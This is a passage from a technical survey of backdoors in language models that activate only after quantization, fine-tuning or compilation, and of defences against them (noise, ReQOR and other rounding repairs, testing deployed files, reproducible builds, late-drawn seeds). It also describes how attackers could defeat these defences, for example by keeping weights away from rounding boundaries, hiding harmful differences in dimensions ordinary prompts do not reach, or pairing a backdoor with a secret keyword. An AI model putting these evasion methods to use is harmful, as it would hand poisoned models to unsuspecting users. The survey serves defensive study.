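The best noise level differs between models, and in the GGUF study it depended more on the model than on the format. Noise of 0.0001 was enough to restore the original security of Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.001 noticeably reduced its performance. For Qwen2.5-3B, 0.001 was the best choice. Egashira and colleagues found these values by trying several and testing the security of the resulting models, and they leave a method for predicting the right value to future work.

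An ordinary user does not know which behaviour to test for, but can pick the largest amount of noise that leaves benchmark scores intact. This requires no security test and would have led to 0.001 for Phi-2. Seo and colleagues' results give this approach some support. They tested three interval attacks, including Song and colleagues' contrastive one, on four models and three harmful behaviours, and averaged each result over three quantization formats. With $\sigma = 0.001$ throughout, the attack success rate was at most 5.6% in 35 of the 36 combinations and 10.9% in the other. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, it was as high as 47.6%. A user who chooses too little noise may therefore feel protected when they are not, and only a security test would reveal the mistake.

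### Attackers who leave a margin

All these attackers had prepared their models for a quantizer without noise. An attacker who expected noise could keep every weight well away from the boundaries, as the publisher of (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) did in the first section. This leaves less room for the clean-up, but at 4 bits there seems to be more than enough. The clean-up also worked with the GGUF attack's estimated intervals, which for NF4 were only 0.0018 wide on average.

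Suppose the attacker centres a range of 0.0018 inside the full interval of 0.0070. Every weight is then at least 0.0026 from a boundary, and noise of 0.001 pushes even the closest weights over it only about 0.5% of the time. For LLM.int8(), the same calculation gives a minimum distance of 0.00024, and the closest weights cross about 41% of the time. Noise would probably keep working at 8 bits, but a careful attacker might defeat it at 4 bits. This is inferred from the average widths, not from a measured attack.

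### Outliers are out of reach

Outlier injection, Zhan and colleagues' method of making chosen weights round to zero, doesn't depend on keeping weights inside narrow intervals. In the toy block (4, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the outlier 4 puts the nearest rounding boundaries at ±1, so the weight 0.3 would have to move by at least 0.7 to avoid rounding to zero. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would move it that far with probability $\Phi(-7)$, about one in a trillion. Noise strong enough to make this likely would ruin the rest of the model.

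Seo and colleagues ran the attack's official code on three models, each with a different harmful behaviour, and quantized each model in three formats. One of the nine attacks failed even without a defence. In the other eight, the average success rate was 68.2% without a defence and 58.7% with noise of 0.001. Noise helped most with a Llama model in FP4, where refusals of harmless requests fell from 52.0% to 26.7%. For the model that complied with dangerous requests, noise slightly increased the attack's success rate in two of the three formats.

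Egashira and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers might make models harder to attack by penalizing large weights during training, since smaller weights produce narrower intervals. This would do little against outliers, because the attacker trains the model last and can insert a large weight wherever it helps the attack.

### When noise is the trigger

Noise can also activate an attack. FAB, the attack that fine-tuning activates, uses random noise in its training. In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues added noise to the released models without fine-tuning them and counted the answers that mentioned McDonald's. They measured the noise in each layer as the square root of the sum of its squares.

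| Version of the attack | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAB | 0.6% | 11.6% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Without noise in training | 0.5% | 0.3% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Without simulated fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 19.4% |

The second row is surprising because that attacker had not trained with noise. Preparing a model for simulated fine-tuning seems to be enough to make it misbehave when its weights change in other ways too. With the full attack, quantization to 4 bits also produced the advertising, in 91.8% of answers, while quantization to 8 bits produced it in only 0.4%.

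Gloaguen and colleagues propose testing a model by adding noise to a copy and checking whether the copy misbehaves. But their result also points to a risk in adding noise as protection. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to $n$ weights has a total size of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If a layer here means one of the model's 16 main blocks, each with about 60 million weights, a size of 2 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.00026, which lies between the two levels that worked against interval attacks. A $\sigma$ of 0.001 would give a size of about 8, which is beyond the tested range, although the attacker had trained with a size of 5. A user who would have been safe with plain 8-bit quantization could therefore activate the advertising by adding protective noise first. This too is an inference, since Gloaguen and colleagues did not combine the two steps.

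The noise in such a layer has very high entropy, but its total size varies by only about one part in 11,000 from draw to draw. An attacker who needs only the size can therefore predict it almost perfectly.

*All-in-One*, the attack on thirteen procedures, probably benefits from noise in the same way. Zhan and colleagues simulated quantization with Gaussian noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and protective noise disturbs the weights similarly. The user's quantizer then adds its own rounding errors, and this attack tends to work better the more the weights change. The paper's main tests used real quantizers without added noise, so how much noise would help the attack has not been measured.

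### Repairs without randomness

Several defences change the rounding or its results by a fixed rule instead. EFRAP, an early one for image classifiers, chooses which way to round each weight based on the rounding error and how well rounding preserves the network's internal signals. Seo and colleagues note that it was built for classifying single images, whereas a language model's errors can accumulate from one token to the next. They left EFRAP out of their tests, which compared their own defence, ReQOR, with three defences for language models.

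QVec pushes the weights against the overall shift that quantization causes. FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors, which is sensible because a weight at the edge of its interval has the largest possible error. QuantGuard uses training to choose whether each weight rounds up or down. The table gives the worst result for each method among the 36 combinations of model, interval attack and behaviour, then the range of changes in MMLU scores relative to the unprotected quantized models. The last column gives the average for outlier injection, which succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence.

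| Defence | What the user must supply | Worst result, interval attacks | Change in MMLU, points | Outlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | A noise level | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | A strength setting | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| FlipGuard | The share of weights to change | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | not tested |
| QuantGuard | 1,000 ordinary samples and a training run | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
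| ReQOR, 32 directions | 50 ordinary prompts | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 50 ordinary prompts | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

Against interval attacks, ReQOR is no safer than noise in the worst case, but it has the advantage of improving the model's ordinary performance. QuantGuard's 63.0% is misleading because it comes from a Gemma model so badly damaged by the attack that it scored about 25% on MMLU even in full precision, no better than guessing. In the other 35 combinations, the figure was at most 3.8%.

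ReQOR's own developers ran the comparison, using one fixed setting each for QVec and FlipGuard. Both methods normally rely on security tests to choose the setting, so they might do better when configured by someone who knows what to look for, which most users don't.

The methods differ much more clearly against outlier injection. In the toy block with an outlier of 4, the only available values are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. QuantGuard can round 0.3 to 0 or to 2, but neither is close, and no choice of rounding can repair a block whose available values are so far apart.

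### Correcting the output instead of the weights

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a small correction to the outputs computed from them. Most modules in a language model multiply their input by a table of weights. For each of these modules, the user collects inputs while the quantized model answers 50 harmless prompts, then feeds each input to both the full-precision and the quantized version of the module. Both versions receive the same input so that the difference between their outputs doesn't include errors from earlier modules.

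Suppose a module outputs two numbers. For one input, the full-precision version gives (1, 1.1) and the quantized version gives (3, 1), so the difference is (−2, 0.1). If most inputs give a similar pattern, the errors lie mainly along the first number. ReQOR corrects only that direction and returns (1, 1). In general, it finds the $r$ directions in which the differences are largest, collects them in a matrix $B$, and replaces the quantized output $f_Q(z)$ with

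$$f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)\,B B^\top$$

where $f_F(z)$ is the full-precision output for the same input $z$. The user can compute the correction once and store it as an adapter, so the full-precision model isn't needed afterwards.

Which directions are corrected matters far more than how many. An attacked Gemma model complied with 88.9% of dangerous requests after quantization. Correcting the 32 strongest directions in each module reduced this to zero, but correcting 32 random ones left it at 85.4%. In nine tests, covering three attacked models in three formats, correcting only the strongest direction stopped the attack completely.

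The main drawback of the correction is that it uses more memory. Across four models, the average size was 9.74 GiB in full precision and 2.81 GiB after quantization. Correcting 32 directions raised the quantized size to 2.90 GiB, and correcting every observed direction raised it to 4.90 GiB, which loses about 30% of the memory saved by quantization. Correcting 32 directions is usually enough, but outlier injection in a seven-billion-weight Qwen model still had success rates of 22.0% in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4. Correcting every observed direction reduced these to at most 1.3%.

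ReQOR works against quite different attacks because it makes the quantized model compute more nearly what the inspected model computes, rather than looking for a backdoor. This directly narrows the validation–deployment gap, so it might also help against *All-in-One*, though Seo and colleagues did not test that. For the same reason, any harm that the inspector missed in the full-precision model will remain after the repair.

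Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who prepare for ReQOR by making the harmful differences hard to see on ordinary inputs. A backdoor with a secret phrase, like the one in AgentQ, might already be hidden in this way, because the harmless prompts would not contain the phrase. On average, the inputs collected from the 50 prompts covered only 29% of the available dimensions, so an attacker would have many others in which to hide the differences. Keeping the prompts private might make such an attack harder. A defender could do this with little loss, because ReQOR worked about equally well with general questions, everyday dialogues, mathematics problems and programming tasks in the three main test cases. In two harder cases, the 32-direction version was less consistent, leaving between 1.1% and 10.9% depending on the prompts.

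### Random rounding and random formats

Neither of the other obvious random defences appears in Seo and colleagues' comparison, so the case for or against them here rests on calculation.

Stochastic rounding sends each weight up or down at random, and favours the closer value in proportion to how close it is. In the attacker's toy block, 0.25 lies between 0 and 0.4 and rounds up with probability 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%. The weight −0.55 rounds to −0.4 with the same probability, and −0.1 rounds to 0 with probability 75%. The block misbehaves only if all three happen, which has a probability of

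$$0.625 \times 0.625 \times 0.75 \approx 29\%$$

With ordinary rounding, the model misbehaves every time. With stochastic rounding, the total averages 0.4, the same value the inspector saw, and there is no noise level to choose. Stochastic rounding is less accurate, however. If weights are spread evenly between the available values, it doubles the average squared rounding error. The larger error may be tolerable at 8 bits but harmful at 4.

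Unlike small noise, stochastic rounding would preserve the average value of small weights that share a block with an outlier. In the block with an outlier of 4, the weight 0.3 would become 2 about 15% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average would still be 0.3. But the individual values would vary so much that the suppressing weights might not work properly. Larger rounding errors would probably also help an attack that responds to any sufficiently large disturbance.

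Choosing a quantization format at random looks much weaker. The GGUF attack targeted nine formats with one Llama file, so a user who picks one of them at random adds 3.2 bits of entropy. Based on the average of Egashira and colleagues' results, such a user would get a model that mentions McDonald's in 61% of its answers. If one of the available formats resists an attack, as GPTQ resisted some interval attacks, using that format every time is better than picking it occasionally.

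### One draw per user

Random noise can defend released weights only if the attacker cannot predict it. Suppose a quantization library added noise from a fixed default seed, as software often does to make results repeatable. An attacker could run the library and read off the noise for each weight. If the noise for one weight is −0.08, the attacker shifts that weight's allowed interval from 0.2 to 0.6 up to 0.28 to 0.68, and the attack proceeds as before. The user therefore has to choose the seed after the model's release. The seed can become public later without harm, because the attacker can no longer change the file.

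Even then, the method and the usual noise levels are public, so an attacker can privately test the model under thousands of random noise draws before release and adjust it until the behaviour activates under most of them. This is another use of expectation over transformation, and it needs no feedback from any victim.

The attacker can also have many victims. If $N$ users each make an independent draw and the attack works with probability $q$, it affects $Nq$ of them on average. A defence that reduces $q$ from 100% to 2% cuts each user's risk by a factor of 50, which is worthwhile, but about 200 of 10,000 users would still end up with a harmful model. Reducing the expected number of victims to one would require a $q$ of 0.01%, or about 13 bits of protection. An online attacker gets repeated chances by resending an input, while a publisher gets them from a large audience or by uploading several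 models.

Different random draws of Gaussian noise may have nearly the same effect, because the effects of individual weights crossing rounding boundaries average out over billions of weights. If so, two users with the same model, format and noise level would usually see the same outcome, and a given attack would work on nearly all such users or nearly none. Attacks would be most likely to succeed against users who add too little noise or none. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular model-sharing platforms had no such defence in place. If a widely used library added noise by default, that would stop the interval attacks published so far for most of its users, but the noise would then be another standard step that attackers could prepare for.

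## Testing the deployed model and keeping procedures reproducible

Most papers on these attacks recommend testing the model again after every transformation, in the form that will run, which is simpler than adding noise. Showing users a downscaled picture applies the same idea to inputs. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the exact quantized files would have exposed the hidden behaviour in all their experiments. In one, they trained translation models to swap friend and foe in military messages. One of them, M2M100, swapped none of these terms at full precision and 85% of them after NF4 quantization.

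Testers have to check for the harm directly. M2M100's BLEU score for translation quality fell only from 33.4 to 31.3 after quantization, so someone who checked only quality might have approved the quantized model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared quality and safety across 51 combinations of model and quantization method, and found that stable quality was not a reliable sign of stable safety.

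The test also has to use the exact file that will be deployed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that two files labelled "INT4" can differ in quantization method, calibration data and other ways, and recommends approving a file only for the toolchain, hardware and tasks used in the test. Dardini and colleagues' results support this. An attack prepared for 8-bit quantization made another translation model, NLLB, swap 84% of the terms at 8 bits, but 46% in NF4 and 5% in FP4, which are both 4-bit formats.

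### What it would cost

Suppose a hub offers one model in nine quantized formats, at three pruning levels and through two compilers. If each user applies only one of these procedures, there are 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 transformed versions to test. If users can combine them, or skip any of them, the number of versions, including the original, is

$$(9+1)\times(3+1)\times(2+1) = 120$$

Some combinations would not run in practice. But a tester should try each compiler on each kind of chip, because the compiler backdoor worked only on graphics chips. With two kinds of chip, the last factor becomes 5 and the total 200.

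*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 model files from Ollama's official library and 22 from Hugging Face on 15 short programming tasks. Testing took a median of 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, which provides a basis for estimating how long such tests take.

Fifteen tasks can show whether a model works at all, but a security test needs more prompts. If a bad behaviour appears in 1% of answers, a tester has a 14% chance of seeing it with 15 prompts and a 95% chance with 300. Gloaguen and colleagues used about 1,500 prompts to measure planted advertising, which would take 50 minutes at two seconds per answer.

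| Versions tested | 15 prompts each | 1,500 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (one procedure at a time) | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
| 120 (all combinations) | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| 200 (all combinations, two kinds of chip) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 hours |

These figures cover one small model, one graphics card and one kind of misbehaviour, and exclude the time to download and convert the files. Larger models would take longer, but processing prompts in batches would save time.

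### Who could run the tests

The publisher could easily spend 12 hours on testing, but may be the attacker. A volunteer who uploads a quantized copy has only one file to test, but users then have to trust the volunteer. Users know which version they will run, but leaving the testing to them wastes a lot of computing time. If 10,000 people each spent 50 minutes testing the same file, they would use about 8,300 hours to get a result that one person could have shared with them.

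The hub is probably the best place for most of the testing. Giving a million models the 12-hour test would take about 12 million hours, which is a lot for a free service. Testing only the 1,000 most popular would take about 12,000 hours, which 16 graphics cards could complete in about a month. The hub could give the rest the seven-minute screen, and withhold or repair any version that failed.

Only the user who fine-tuned a model can test it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviours they planted emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a user can check early and abandon a bad run.

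Current practice falls well short of this. None of the registries that Patodiya examined documented any functional testing. Seven of the 305 Ollama files solved at most six of 164 programming tasks in a longer test, and Ollama was still serving at least five of them two months later, with no warning on their pages. The conversion software llama.cpp offers only partial protection, because it requires calibration for its lowest-bit formats but not for the 2-bit and 3-bit formats in which these failures occurred. A registry that misses failures this severe is unlikely to detect a model that occasionally inserts advertisements.

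### What a test can miss

Running more test prompts does little to reveal an attack that depends on a secret trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of their attack that needs both fine-tuning and a keyword. After fine-tuning on programming exercises, the model mentioned McDonald's in 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained the keyword and in 0.1% when it did not. A tester who ran 1,500 prompts without the keyword would expect one or two mentions, which are easy to dismiss as chance.

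Backdoor detectors try to find such triggers without knowing them in advance. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors on two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 photographs and one for German traffic signs. Both classifiers contained a simple backdoor activated by a small white square.

| Precision | Backdoors detected, out of 10 attempts | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, traffic signs |
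|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8 bits | 0 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4 bits | 1 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

Four of the five detectors Pandey and Ye tested had already missed both backdoors at full precision, so their conclusion that 8-bit quantization neutralizes all the detectors rests on a change in only one, Neural Cleanse. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer on any picture, and treats an unusually small pattern as suspicious. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for the attacker's answer had a size of 215.6, and the median was 282.1. At 8 bits, the size was 27.9 for every answer.

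Ten identical results suggest that the search itself failed. Pandey and Ye blame the loss of useful gradients, which the search follows. Their 4-bit test avoided part of this problem by rounding the weights and then running the model with ordinary arithmetic. Neural Cleanse still caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but rounding had reduced that model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, so few people would have deployed it. A defender might therefore do better by converting an 8-bit model's rounded weights back to ordinary numbers before running the detector. The study covers only one attack and one type of network, so it is weak evidence about language models.

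Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantization. This makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, which is present before and after quantization, but it would miss one that quantization activates. Compiled models are even harder to test because, as Chen and colleagues explain, compilation usually removes the code that computes gradients.

### Disturbing the model on purpose

A test that requires less computation is to alter a copy of the model slightly and check whether its behaviour changes abruptly. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding noise or using 4-bit quantization, both of which activated their planted advertising without fine-tuning. The quantization also exposed a version of the attack trained without noise, with advertising in 55.5% of answers.

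They published no results for the same probes on unattacked models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, because unattacked models can also change abruptly. Patodiya found that a 4-bit version of the unattacked Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 132 of 164 programming tasks, while three 3-bit versions and a 2-bit version solved none. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken an unattacked model's safeguards, as it did in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

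Even a fairly accurate probe would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a hub probes 10,000 models, ten of them malicious. If the probe catches all ten but also flags 5% of the others, only about 2% of the roughly 510 flagged models are malicious. The hub could narrow the list by applying the same disturbance to unattacked models from the same family and comparing the results. Testing for an unusual behaviour, such as mentioning one restaurant chain, would cause few false alarms, but the tester has to think to look for it.

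Adding noise also fails to expose interval attacks. The Phi-2 model that Egashira and colleagues attacked kept writing secure code at full precision at every noise level they tried. Quantizing it in the format the user plans to use would have exposed the attack.

### Rebuilding a file to check it

A test result is useful to other people only if they run the same file. With a deterministic procedure, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes to check that a file is what its publisher says it is. Software distributors already work this way. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites Debian, a version of Linux in which more than 96% of packages were identical in repeated builds.

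Some model developers now sign their released weights, but the signature does not cover a quantized copy made by someone else. That person can sign the copy too, which proves who made it but not that they quantized the original weights honestly. Proving that requires quantizing the signed weights again and getting the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to reproduce their quantized files exactly. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler, processor and arithmetic settings that produced a file. These can cause small differences in rounding, which can change the scales that the quantizer chooses. In four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. A single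 compiler setting removed the differences between the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, but llama.cpp does not use it by default.

If honest rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest converter can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of a model's weights undetected if the changes were scattered, or 16 million weights in a model with eight billion. Their statistical test also missed a targeted change to the weights that represent tokens. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact matches.

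Rebuilding a file catches a tampered quantizer such as QURA but not a malicious publisher, because an untampered quantizer applied to malicious weights produces the same harmful file every time. Patodiya found a non-malicious example of this problem: five of the broken Ollama files exactly matched fresh conversions of the original weights, so they were authentic but still useless. Similarly, recording the calibration data proves which data the converter used but doesn't show whether they were safe. A hub therefore has to test the file as well as rebuild it.

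### Drawing the seed late

Randomness makes a deployed model harder to test and a procedure harder to reproduce. If a user adds noise before quantizing, testing one noisy copy establishes little about the next. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of random draws produce a harmful model, a tester needs about 300 draws without a failure, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 5%. At 50 minutes per test, that takes 250 hours for a single format. One test is enough if the tester records the seed, everyone uses it, and the rest of the software is also reproducible.

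A seed that the attacker knows in advance offers no protection, however. One compromise is to draw it after the attacker can no longer change the model:

1. The publisher uploads the weights, and the hub records their hash.
2. The hub takes a seed from a later public event that neither side can predict or control, such as a lottery draw.
3. The hub adds the noise, quantizes the model, tests the result and signs it.
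4. The hub publishes the seed, so that anyone can rebuild the file.

As with a password salt, publishing the seed late does no harm, but how it is chosen matters. If the hub calculated the seed from the file's hash alone, a publisher could calculate it too before uploading, and keep adjusting an unimportant weight until a favourable seed came up. If the hub's staff could choose the seed freely, a dishonest employee could try thousands and pick a favourable one.

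Sharing one draw also makes testing more useful. In the earlier example, an attack that survives 2% of draws reaches about 200 of 10,000 users who each add their own noise, and the hub cannot test their copies. If they all use the hub's copy, there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 are exposed, but a single test could reveal the problem before anyone downloads the file.

The attacker can still try again with new uploads. With 50 versions and an independent draw for each, the chance that at least one attack survives is about 64%. The attacker could then use the published seeds to work out which version to promote. The hub's test might catch that version, but probably not if the attack also needs a secret keyword. Limiting uploads would help, although an attacker can open new accounts. A late seed also does little against outlier injection, which works under almost any draw. The case for this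 scheme rests on the analogy with salts and on these calculations, not on experiments with models.
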